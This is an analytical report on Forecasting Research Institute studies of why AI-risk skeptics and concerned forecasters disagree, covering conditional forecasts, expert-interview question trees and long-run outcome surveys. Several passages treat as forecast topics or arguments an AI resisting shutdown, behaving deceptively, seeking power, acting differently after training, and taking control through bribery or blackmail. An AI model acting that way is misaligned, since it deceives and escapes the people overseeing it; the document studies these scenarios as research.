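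For most questions, the expected effect was slight. In the median pair, disagreement would shrink on 15 of the 36 entries, stay the same on 7 and grow on 14. Besides the METR question, Rosenberg and colleagues single out one about whether the computing power needed for the best performance on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a month. Nearly everyone considered such a drop a bad sign, because it would suggest that AI had learned to improve itself, but it would remove only 1.43% of the median pair's disagreement.

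The study's most quoted figure, a 5% narrowing of the gap, comes from the answers to the METR question by one pair, Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the METR question resolves yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, initial forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

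To weight the two outcomes, FRI combined the pair's chances of a yes through the geometric mean of their odds:

√(15/85 × 31.5/68.5) ≈ 0.285, which is a probability of 22.17%.

On the log measure, the pair's disagreement is 0.493 today, 0.696 after a yes and 0.401 after a no. The weighted average of the last two is 0.466, a fall of 5.35% before rounding. Weighted in the same way, the expected gap in percentage points is

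22.17% × 30.3 + 77.83% × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

The gap therefore narrows by about 1.0 point. Rosenberg and colleagues give a narrowed gap of 21.48 points because they apply the log measure's 5.35% reduction to the gap in points.

The gap between Blake and Yael narrows only if the test hasn't found the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030 and Yael becomes less worried. If the test does find them, Yael becomes more worried and the gap widens by more than seven points. Blake barely moves in either case. The group medians show the same pattern. If the test found nothing, the concerned median would fall from 25% to 22.78% and the skeptics' median would stay at 0.1%. If it found the abilities, the medians would still be 24 points apart.

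Yael would not expect the gap to narrow. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes replaces the combined 22.17%, and falls to 20.9 points if Blake's 15% does. The expected convergence is therefore mostly Blake's prediction that Yael will be less worried in 2031 because less will have happened than Yael expects.

The same mechanism explains much of the ranking. The 11 entries with the highest median VOD are all events that the skeptics thought less likely than the concerned group did, and that would leave the median concerned participant more worried if they happened than if they didn't. If little happens, as the skeptics expect, those concerned participants will become less worried. One pair of participants showed the reverse on a robotics question. Flint gave a 75% chance that a robot would be able to assemble a complex model car, and Yael gave 33%. Yael would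 become more worried if a robot could do this, and Flint's view would not change, so this pair's disagreement should grow by 10.36%, although the median pair's should shrink.

Pairs also varied widely around the 5% figure. Riley, a concerned participant, gave a 55% chance of a yes on the METR question and would lower their risk forecast from 30% to 23.89% after a no. Flint gave a 1% chance of a yes. For these two, the answer would remove 23.19% of the disagreement in expectation. For many other pairs it would remove none, and a few would disagree more.

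One reason is that the concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues write that nearly all participants would become more worried, but they also describe several who would not. Xander would have added ten percentage points because dangerous AI would be closer than expected. Zoe would have been a bit less worried, because a yes would show that people were testing AI systems well enough to catch the behaviour. Riley was unsure how the two effects would balance. Among the skeptics, only James thought the abilities were probably not very dangerous. He noted that a system might have them in a very weak form, and that people would probably strengthen their safeguards after discovering them.

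### Why some answers would push them apart

On the question about alignment researchers, the median pair's disagreement would grow by 10.33%, the largest increase in the study. Riley began at 30% and gave a 20% chance that at least three of the five researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's forecast would fall to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%, gave the event a 1% chance and would not change her forecast if it happened.

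Both expected the answer to be no, which would make Riley more worried. On average, the gap would widen from 30 to about 32.9 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues give 33.1 because they again applied a percentage from the log measure to the gap in percentage points.

As in the METR result, the skeptic thinks the event less likely than the concerned participant does, but here the event would be good news, so the concerned participant would be discouraged if it didn't happen. The six short-run questions with the lowest VOD all concern events that would reassure the median concerned participant, including a pause in AI research, a collapse in investment and a solution to the alignment problem. An uneventful 2020s would therefore reassure the concerned group because dangerous AI had not appeared, but also discourage them because no solutions had appeared either. The study does not estimate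 which effect would be larger.

### Four explanations for the small effects

Rosenberg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the short-run questions account for so little of the dispute. One is that seven years of evidence may be too little to settle what will happen over the following seventy, up to 2100. The growth question offers some support for this, since it resolves 40 years later than the others and had more value to the concerned group than any of them, at a median of 8.93% of the maximum. But it had almost no value to the skeptics, so a later date alone does not make a question informative.

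The skeptics' low starting point explains why they contribute so little to the expected convergence. The total-probability rule implies that someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect a large rise. But the low starting point does not explain why the concerned participants, who had plenty of room to move in both directions, also expected to learn little. When we compare each person's best question with their own maximum, the skeptics expected to learn more than the concerned group did.

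FRI may also have missed the best questions, a possibility McCaslin and colleagues pursued by interviewing experts. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that no single question would narrow the disagreement much, because people who had such a question available would already disagree less. That would follow if talking about a good crux were enough to settle it. But Alice and Bob, the invented pair who differed only over whether explosive growth was coming, had a nearly perfect crux and still disagreed, so a search could in principle find a question like theirs.

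Finally, participants may have imagined different events when they assumed the answer to a question was yes, as in the example of the AI that resists being shut down. Even the written criteria did not rule this out. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study, on the forum LessWrong, argued that one criterion was much harder than the others for leading models that run on specialised hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers.

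All four may be partly right, and FRI's data are not enough to rank them. The last would be the easiest to test. FRI could describe a specific incident in detail, ask both camps what they would forecast if it happened, and see whether their answers were closer together than their answers to the original question.

### Reasons to doubt the conditional forecasts

Rosenberg and colleagues know of little evidence that people are good at conditional forecasts of this kind. Forecasters rarely get feedback on them, because half of the conditions never come about and the ultimate question will not resolve for decades. In one informal check within the study, participants did not predict their own reactions well. The concerned group mostly expected its forecasts to change little if governments adopted particular AI policies, but three of its members lowered their forecasts during the study because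 of the political response to AI. The group's median fell by five points in eight weeks, more than twice the drop it expected if the METR question resolved no after more than seven years.

Repeating a question could also change the answer. In the flash version of the question about two AI disasters, the median concerned participant would have raised their forecast of the risk to 37% after a yes. In the in-depth version, the median after a yes was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. Concerned participants also disagreed widely in the in-depth version, with one giving 90% and another 6%.

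Starting forecasts also varied from one occasion to another. Rosenberg and colleagues give Yael's as 22.9% for the METR question and 17.5% for the robotics question. That 5.4-point difference is larger than the 3.5 points by which a no on the METR question would lower Yael's forecast. Given this variation, an expected narrowing of one point in a particular pair is hard to distinguish from noise.

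The forecasts for a no deserve particular caution because FRI calculated them from the other three probabilities, so any error in those carries over. If Yael had given 25.5% after a yes on the METR question instead of 30.5%, the implied forecast after a no would have been 21.7% instead of 19.4%, and the expected drop in Yael's forecast after a no would have been 1.2 points instead of 3.5. Most of the convergence in the study comes from questions resolving no, so it depends largely on numbers that participants did not state.

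The questions could also be read in two ways. A participant asked to assume that the US government had passed strict AI laws might consider how the laws would change the risk, other things being equal, or what kind of world would pass such laws, perhaps one in which AI had already caused serious alarm. Based on the written reasons, Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took the second reading. So a higher risk forecast under a new law would not mean that the participant thought the law was harmful, and the results are not a sound basis for ranking policies.

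The 5% figure is an estimate for one question. FRI did not ask for forecasts that assumed several answers at once, so the study has no estimate of how much everything people learn by 2030 would change their views. The combined effect could be considerably larger, depending on how much the questions overlap. For example, if METR finds dangerous abilities, AI can probably also write and release other AI.

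With 11 people on each side, many of the rankings could also have come out differently by chance. Rosenberg and colleagues' uncertainty analysis found that only a small number of questions, including the concerned group's top ones, kept a fairly high rank once chance was allowed for. They could not reliably tell many of the others apart. Single scores can be fragile too. For the skeptics, the METR question scored 0.05% of the maximum in its flash version and 0.90% in its in-depth version, an 18-fold difference for nearly the same question.

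Another objection came from a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, who found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading, and thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. The study's definition is broader than extinction but still excludes many futures that such a person fears. News that made those futures seem much more likely might barely change their forecast on the ultimate question, in which case the VOI figures would understate how much they had learned about AI risk.

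## Expert interviews in search of more informative questions

The 2023 participants may have expected to learn little because nobody had asked them the right questions. They and FRI's staff had come up with most of the cruxes, and specialists might have known better ones. The conditional trees project tests this explanation most directly. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds, wrote questions about those events, and measured how much superforecasters and experts expected to learn from the answers. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause extinction by 2100, defined as in the 2022 tournament.

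### Building a tree

A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram that links events by probabilities. It starts from a person's forecast on the ultimate question and splits at each nearer-term event into a yes branch and a no branch. Each path ends in a new forecast on that question.

Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer asked for the expert's probability of extinction, and then for events by about 2030 that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. The expert picked the best one and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming it had happened. They then did the same for 2050 and 2070. Experts who expected rapid progress could choose earlier dates, and those who already thought extinction very likely sometimes looked for events that would lower their probability instead. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the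 most valuable questions.

FRI's staff turned these ideas into questions with exact rules. One expert imagined AI locking many people out of some important part of their lives, perhaps by putting them on a watchlist, while the authorities responded feebly. FRI called the resulting question "administrative disempowerment". It resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems do any of several things in a country, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The question leaves out the authorities' feeble response, which may have been much of what worried the expert.

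McCaslin and colleagues had hoped to interview people with a wide range of views, but 13 of the 21 experts put the risk above 10% and only one put it below 1%. The questions therefore mostly reflect what concerned experts thought important.

### Choosing which questions to test

The interviews produced 75 questions, too many for anyone to forecast carefully. Eight superforecasters, all of whom took part in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, spent about a minute on each. Five colleagues of the research team who knew the concerned experts' views well ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. FRI kept 11 questions and later restored two that it had dropped.

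The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of these 13 questions. Eleven experts also took part, but each answered only three or six questions, chosen at random, so each question they were shown had answers from four to six experts. None of the experts saw the two restored questions.

The first-round rankings were a poor predictor of which questions the experts would value. For 2030, the questions their stand-ins ranked highly tended to be the ones the experts found least informative. FRI had included one question picked at random from the bottom half of the rankings, about AI systems buying goods and services on their own, and it came second among the experts' 2030 questions. The superforecasters' highest-scoring question overall was one of the two that FRI had dropped and then restored. Some of the 62 questions left out may well have been better than those FRI tested.

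### One tree in numbers

Only the superforecasters made forecasts for combinations of answers. Seven of them considered all 16 possible outcomes of four questions. A simplified version of their tree uses two:

- By 2030, at least 60% of a panel of experts in virology and synthetic biology think that, within 70 years, it will probably be possible to create a pathogen that could threaten human extinction, and at least 30% think it could probably be done for under $5 million.
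- By 2050, AI kills more than a million people within a year without any human intending it, and a panel of experts judges that the world's response has hardly reduced the risk of a repeat.

The tree starts from an average extinction forecast of 0.94%. The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both questions would resolve yes, which would raise their forecast to 6.21%. If both resolved no, their forecast would fall by about half. In the full tree, yes answers to all four questions would multiply the forecast by 10.7, to about 10%, and no answers to all four would reduce it to about 0.3%.

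The 2023 study had no forecasts of this kind. For a single person with the averages above, the branch with two yes answers alone would contribute about 3.5% of the maximum value of information (VOI). Combining questions can therefore help, but two of the four questions in the full tree run until 2050.

The starting forecast had also changed. In July 2023 the superforecasters' average was 0.25%. By the combined survey in the first half of 2024, one superforecaster had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself may have caused the increases. For most of the individual questions, the superforecasters expected, on average, that a yes would change their forecasts by a smaller factor than these two forecasts changed in under a year.

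### Which questions came out on top

The table gives the average percent of maximum for ten of the questions. Deep learning is the technique behind today's leading AI systems.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Resolving by 2030** | | |
| Administrative disempowerment by AI | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning at least doubles every two years from 2023 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
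| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| A leading laboratory's AI system behaves deceptively | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| AI systems buy goods and services on their own on a large scale | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| **Resolving by 2040 or later** | | |
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is inadequate | 6.34% | not asked |
| Developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $5 million after it seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
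| High spending on AI, difficult alignment and little political attention to safety, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 (from a forecasting platform) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Administrative disempowerment was the top 2030 question for both groups, but one superforecaster accounts for most of its score in the first column. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, a score of 25% of the maximum. The other seven averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. They thought the event much more likely, at 18% on average, but most would have changed their forecasts little or not at all. The high score for the question about a million deaths also comes from one person.

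These rankings are fragile. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions in either group. The superforecasters' scores for 2030 questions also had almost no correlation with the scores they had given in the one-minute round two months earlier (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). All of them had given the deep-learning revenue question a value of zero in that round, but it later ranked second. The person who gave the 25% score had given that same question 1.8% in the earlier round, when the wording was the same.

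### Compared with popular platform questions

McCaslin and colleagues compared the tree questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites, Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 tree questions scored higher with the superforecasters than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10).

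The platform questions were easy to beat, since people had chosen to answer them out of interest and not because they were informative about extinction. Two of them scored 0.00%, one on whether a language model will beat a top grandmaster at chess and one on whether AI will make a good feature film on request. The best platform question, on whether OpenAI will announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. The average tree question for 2030 scored nine times as high as the average platform question, but that was still only 1.2%, or about 0.8% without the one very high answer on disempowerment.

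The interviews turned up subjects that the websites had neglected. Fifteen of the 21 experts named signs of progress or failure in alignment, and 35% of the tree questions dealt with alignment, compared with 18% of the website questions. Concrete harms from AI were the subject of 33% of the tree questions and 10% of the website questions. A member of FRI's team also compared 31 ideas about alignment from the interviews with the websites' existing questions and found that those questions wholly or mostly covered only two.

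### Later dates helped only the experts

Questions resolving after 2030 were much more informative to the experts, averaging 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. The difference remained when FRI removed any single question or person. For the superforecasters, the averages were 1.5% and 1.2%, too close to suggest a real difference. The 2023 question about economic growth by 2070 had produced the same split.

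The experts' results support the idea that seven years is too short to learn much about the rest of the century. One question, about developers disabling an AI that seeks power, appeared in both studies. In 2023, with a deadline of 2030, it scored 0.04% for the median skeptic and 0.38% for the median concerned participant. In the other study, with a deadline of 2050 and a lower cost threshold, it averaged 1.59% for the superforecasters and 3.00% for the experts. Averages tend to exceed medians when a few people give very high scores, so the later deadline probably explains only part of the increase.

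But a later question can also score well because it is almost the same as the ultimate question. Someone who knows in 2070 whether aligned artificial general intelligence exists will also know a good deal about whether the danger has passed, so the question is informative but a poor early warning.

### What the two groups valued

Of the 13 questions that both groups answered, including two from the platforms, only three were in the top half for both. These covered administrative disempowerment, power-seeking AI, and the combination of high spending, difficult alignment and political neglect. Superforecasters tended to find questions about concrete harms more informative, while experts also valued questions about advanced abilities and alignment.

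Sometimes the groups drew opposite conclusions from the same event. If no aligned artificial general intelligence existed by 2070, their forecasts would move further apart. The experts would on average raise their extinction forecasts by half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth, perhaps because they would take it to mean that nobody had built artificial general intelligence of any kind.

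A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised by another result, that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if administrative disempowerment happened as if it didn't. The reader pointed out that such a warning could also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that very few experts had answered the question, and that this sort of harm might provoke little response or be hard to reverse. In the 2023 study, whose concerned participants overlapped substantially with these experts, people had expected to become less worried after two AI disasters that killed many people or did great damage, mostly because such disasters could frighten governments into acting. So even the direction of an expert's update may depend on what sort of disaster the question describes.

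### Incoherent forecasts and heavy costs

Many forecasters first gave conditional forecasts that contradicted their overall ones, so FRI asked them for revisions, as it had in 2023. The revisions made the numbers consistent but could not show whether the forecasts reflected what people would really think in 2030.

The method also takes a lot of work. FRI needed 24 interviews and eight question writers to produce 13 carefully tested questions, nearly two interviews per question. Experts readily suggested ideas but were much less willing to make forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions, and suggest that language models or paid crowds could do some of the work.

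### The public versions on Metaculus

In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues opened a Metaculus question series containing the ultimate question, four of the most informative indicators, and pairs of conditional questions linking each indicator to extinction.

The public forecasts of extinction are as divided as those in FRI's studies. By January 2025, 44 people had answered the Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. Their median forecast was 1% but their mean was 19.1%, so some of them must have given very high numbers. By October 2025, the question had 76 forecasters and a community forecast of 2%.

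The indicators have attracted fewer people. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, 16 forecasters gave 7.9% in January 2025, well below the averages of 16% for the study's superforecasters and 37% for its experts. In Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting*, which is about power-seeking behaviour, 12 forecasters gave 70%, above both groups' averages. In Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two* (2024), 29 forecasters gave 40% in September 2025, after the forecast had moved by 20 points in a week.

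FRI also reworded the question about a million deaths. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people, will the* (2024) is conditional on the deaths and covers only whether the response will be insufficient. Its forecast of 69% in December 2024 therefore can't be compared with the superforecasters' 6%, which was the probability of both the deaths and an insufficient response.

None of these figures shows how informative the indicators are. Measuring that would require enough forecasts on the conditional pairs. At most a few dozen people forecast each indicator, too few for the larger test that FRI wanted.

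### Did better questions change the 2023 result?

The interviews did not produce questions resolving by 2030 that were clearly more informative than the cruxes of the 2023 study. In 2023, the best short-run question scored 1.15% for the median skeptic and 2.43% for the median concerned participant. The best tree question for 2030 averaged 3.55% for the superforecasters and 1.26% for the experts, but the superforecasters' average falls to about 0.5% without one person. These results are consistent with the 2023 finding that short-run answers would change few minds, at least among people much like that study's participants.

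The two searches were not fully independent, because FRI drew on the expert interviews when it looked for cruxes in 2023. One of the skeptics' top five questions that year, about an intergovernmental AI body with a budget above $20 million, closely matches an idea from the interviews. The tree study also gives no figure comparable to the 5% narrowing of the gap between Blake and Yael, because McCaslin and colleagues used the value of discrimination only to help choose questions for the longer survey. A much better question for 2030 could still exist, possibly among the 64 that the experts never rated.

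## Long-run forecasts and written reasons: where the two sides differ

The 2023 participants expected events before 2030 to settle little of their dispute, and FRI's search for better questions did not change that. That leaves the other three explanations that Rosenberg and colleagues considered: misunderstanding, different expectations for the years after 2030, and different worldviews.

### Whether the camps understood each other

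At the end of the project, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. It then compared each group's arguments for its own side with the arguments the other group gave for that side. The lists largely matched. Both camps knew that the skeptics distrust theoretical arguments without real examples and think it would be very hard to kill everyone. Both also knew that the concerned group considers alignment an unsolved problem and expects competition to make developers careless.

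Each summary left out an important argument, though. The main points of the concerned group's summary did not include the skeptics' argument that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, although a couple of the group's members mentioned how long it would take to bring AI into the economy. The skeptics' summary omitted the concerned group's argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right.

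Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in one part of their report and strong evidence in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate. The researchers judged the match by reading the answers. That is an easier test than having participants argue the other side's case to judges who don't know who is writing. People can also state an argument correctly without knowing how much weight its supporters give it or how they would apply it to a new case. FRI did not ask participants whether they felt understood, and some volunteered that the other group had misunderstood them.

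Ezra Karger, FRI's research director and a co-author of the study, was more confident in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He rejected the misunderstanding explanation but said readers should judge for themselves. Participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and he saw no evidence that 1,000 would have produced agreement. He argued that critics can always say participants needed more time. His range fits the skeptics better than the concerned group, whose median member worked 31 hours.

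### Agreement about ability, disagreement about power

The study's clearest agreement came from a survey about long-term outcomes, which one participant had suggested. FRI defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, as judged by a panel of American economists. The median concerned participant gave an 88% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 90%.

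FRI asked both groups when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics said never. Some participants said they would not necessarily consider this change bad.

Rosenberg and colleagues reread the written reasons and called three skeptics to learn why the group expected centuries to pass between the two events. One reason was that a system can handle 95% of mental work and still fail at a long tail of important tasks, as self-driving cars have. Another was Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning. On this view, an AI would need physical skills to gain control of resources. The skeptics also thought AI might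 run out of useful training data, and two of them said they would reconsider if AI could learn from sensory data much as people do.

Concerned participants replied that an AI would not need robots, because it could act through computer systems or people it bribed or blackmailed. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, so that much more capable systems would soon follow.

The survey divided the possible situations in 2100 into 11 outcomes. The table gives the median probability for each outcome except "other". Well-being is for the median person and is rated on a ten-point scale.

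| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI, or people using it, at least halves the population without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
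| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly through human misuse | 2% | 4% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4, mainly without human intent | 1% | 2.5% |
| People develop powerful AI but do not deploy it widely | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

Including "other", the medians add up to about 92% for the concerned group and 78% for the skeptics. They need not total 100% because each median is taken separately.

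Karger was struck by the forecasts of well-being. If powerful AI is in wide use and the population has not collapsed, the concerned group's medians imply roughly a 75% chance that well-being is high, while the skeptics' imply about 30%. The concerned group, which fears extinction more, is therefore also more hopeful about what happens if it is avoided, while the skeptics expect less extreme outcomes in both directions.

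The skeptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would be developed but not widely deployed. He also took this as a sign that they were confident in human coordination, which is only partly justified because the outcome also includes AI that is too expensive to deploy.

### The next thousand years

FRI classed six of the outcomes as bad: the three kinds of extinction, the halving of the population, and the two in which well-being falls below 4. It then asked when one of them would happen.

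| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, so the two groups may be even closer than these figures suggest.

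As Rosenberg and colleagues note, the skeptics spread the risk more evenly over the thousand years than the concerned group does. But the skeptics' medians still work out at about 10% per century before 2100, 12% in the next century and only 2.4% per century after that. Both groups therefore expect the danger to fade eventually, though the concerned group thinks nearly all of it will have passed by 2100.

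Karger concluded that much of the disagreement is about timing. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, found this alarming because she had assumed that skeptics expected society to make AI safe. She reasoned that if skeptics mainly expect things to take longer to go wrong, they have reason to support many of the same precautions, though less urgently.

The agreement depends heavily on how broad the set of bad outcomes is. Before 2100, low well-being accounts for about six-sevenths of the skeptics' total and extinction for less than a hundredth, while extinction accounts for about two-thirds of the concerned group's total. One person may be thinking of a global surveillance state and another of human extinction, and both count towards the agreement. The later forecasts cover only the set as a whole, so we can't tell how much of the skeptics' 30% is extinction.

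Summaries can easily lose these details. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that skeptics saw a 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes" over a thousand years. It also gives the 2022 tournament's extinction forecasts and then says that "both groups" expected powerful AI by 2100, although that forecast came from the 22 people in the 2023 study.

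### Curves that part after 2030

Forecasters can disagree about timing and still make similar short-run forecasts. For example, two forecasters might both expect AI to do 10% of the world's paid work in 2030, but one expects its share to double every three years and the other expects it to rise by one percentage point a year. If we extend these trends back to 2023, they never differ by more than about two points, so data from before 2030 would hardly show which forecaster was right. By 2039, the first expects 80% and the second 19%.

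This fits the tournament better than the 2023 study, where the camps already disagreed on many short-run questions, but it helps explain why the 2023 participants expected to learn so little by 2030. It also suggests that useful evidence may come before 2100. If people are still firmly in control in 2060, that will be evidence against a median date of 2045.

The two groups' forecasts of economic growth already differed for the period before 2070. The median chance of growth above 15% in at least one year of that period was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. The skeptics' 2% is consistent with their 90% for powerful AI, because the growth deadline is 30 years earlier and they expected businesses to adopt AI slowly.

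Participants disagreed about what such growth would mean, even within their own camps. Ten would become more worried about existential catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their forecasts. In the concerned group, five would become more worried and six less worried. Among the skeptics, five would become more worried, two would become less worried, and four would not change their forecasts.

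Those who would worry less mostly saw the growth as a sign that people had learned to control very capable AI. Xander, a concerned participant, would lower their forecast from about 35% to perhaps 25%, because anyone who had lived through a year of such growth would know that advanced AI had not killed everyone that year. Hank, a skeptic, thought a world where everyone shared the same AI-made technology might be more vulnerable to disruption. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who argue about whether AI will cause explosive growth should spend more time on what that growth would imply for the risk.

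### The reasons participants gave

Many skeptics started from the assumption that the world changes slowly. Blake pointed out that old technologies often outlast predictions that they will disappear because people are attached to them. The concerned group more often started from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived, since large mammals died out on most continents soon after humans got there. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the skeptics, it was that AI would end a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while for the concerned group, it was that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves.

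Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that the two camps used the same arithmetic to reach opposite conclusions. A skeptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. Five steps at 50% each give about a 3% chance of extinction. A concerned forecaster lists what must go right for humanity to survive, and the same numbers give about a 3% chance of survival. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but each result holds only if the list is complete and nothing outside it leads to the same outcome. Each step's probability must also be estimated as if the earlier steps had happened, because one failure may make the next more likely.

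The camps also differed in how far they trusted arguments with many steps. Blake, a skeptic, told a concerned participant that "reality usually overwhelms theory". Wesley, who was in the concerned camp, thought comparisons with past events were less useful for AI than for most forecasts, so he relied more on arguments about AI itself. Rosenberg and colleagues expect this difference to frustrate readers on both sides, because concerned readers will find few refutations of particular arguments and skeptical readers will find few concrete accounts of how a disaster would unfold.

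When the skeptics did argue about particulars, they often doubted that an AI would want to kill everyone. Blake observed that people kill cockroaches at home but nobody would try to hunt down every one. Others thought violence and deception had serious downsides, or expected AI trained on human material to pick up human values. Concerned participants answered that an AI might harm people without hating them. It might divert the resources they depend on to some other purpose, or remove them because they could interfere. Stella argued that a system could imitate human behaviour in training without thinking as humans do, and then act differently in a new situation.

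The difficulty of killing the last survivors cannot explain the whole gap. FRI also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. This 32-fold difference is far smaller than the 250-fold difference on existential catastrophe at the start of the study, but it is still large.

The skeptics also expected people to respond better to danger. Blake credited humans with "a far stronger collective sense of self preservation" than the concerned group did. This seems to conflict with the skeptics' low forecast for governments requiring AI testing by 2030, unless they expected governments to act only after seeing serious harm. Several skeptics said people would react as the threat grew.

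### How much the reasons explain

Of the possible explanations, Rosenberg and colleagues were least able to test differences in worldview. They noticed these differences in participants' discussions but did not measure them separately. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said there was significant evidence for this explanation but that it was much harder to study with data. He also said FRI had no coherent account of the two worldviews.

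Each camp's greater trust in its own experts fits the explanation, but neither this pattern nor the written reasons show where that trust comes from. A forecaster may arrive at a number through instinct, habit or the influence of people around them, and find arguments for it afterwards. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research on motivated reasoning and leave open how much explicit argument shaped participants' beliefs.

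They list professional training, personality and social incentives among the possible causes. The skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which might mean they were more conscientious, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. FRI tested neither idea. Training is at least as plausible a cause, since most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who are used to questions where past frequencies are often a good guide.

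Tournament participants who gave high forecasts for danger from AI also tended to give high forecasts for other dangers. Karger thought this could reflect a general belief that the world is fragile. He acknowledged that a single belief about AI could also produce the whole pattern, if people who expect powerful AI also expect it to make pandemics and nuclear war more likely.

A question about the past would help separate these explanations, because AI could not have influenced the answer. Karger's favourite is whether the world came close to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, which he hoped to study in later work. If the concerned group thinks the world came much closer than the skeptics do, part of the dispute about AI probably stems from an earlier disagreement about how fragile civilisation is.

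## What happened to the short-run questions

Most of the short-run questions from 2022 and 2023 run until about 2030, but some of the tournament's questions have already resolved. Enough has also happened since 2023 to judge how several of the cruxes stand.

### How accurate the tournament's forecasters were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own field. It also compared both groups with educated members of the public and with two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

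FRI reported differences in accuracy in standard deviations, which put errors in dollars, tonnes and test scores on one scale. The most and least accurate groups of tournament participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th people in a ranking of 100. This difference was not statistically significant. The public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about third from the bottom of the same ranking.

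The simple rules were much harder to beat, and individual superforecasters and experts did no better than either. According to FRI, this is because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. FRI found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend.

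Extending a trend line requires no view about the dangers of AI, yet it did at least as well as individual participants who had spent months on the subject. A forecaster can therefore score well on these questions without a correct view of AI risk, and we should not expect to learn from the scores whose view is correct.

FRI found almost no correlation between accuracy and forecasts of risk by 2100. A weak link is still possible, because even if all 169 participants had answered every question, only a correlation of about 0.15 or more would have been significant. The accuracy scores cover hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so a link between accuracy about AI and concern about AI might not show up in them.

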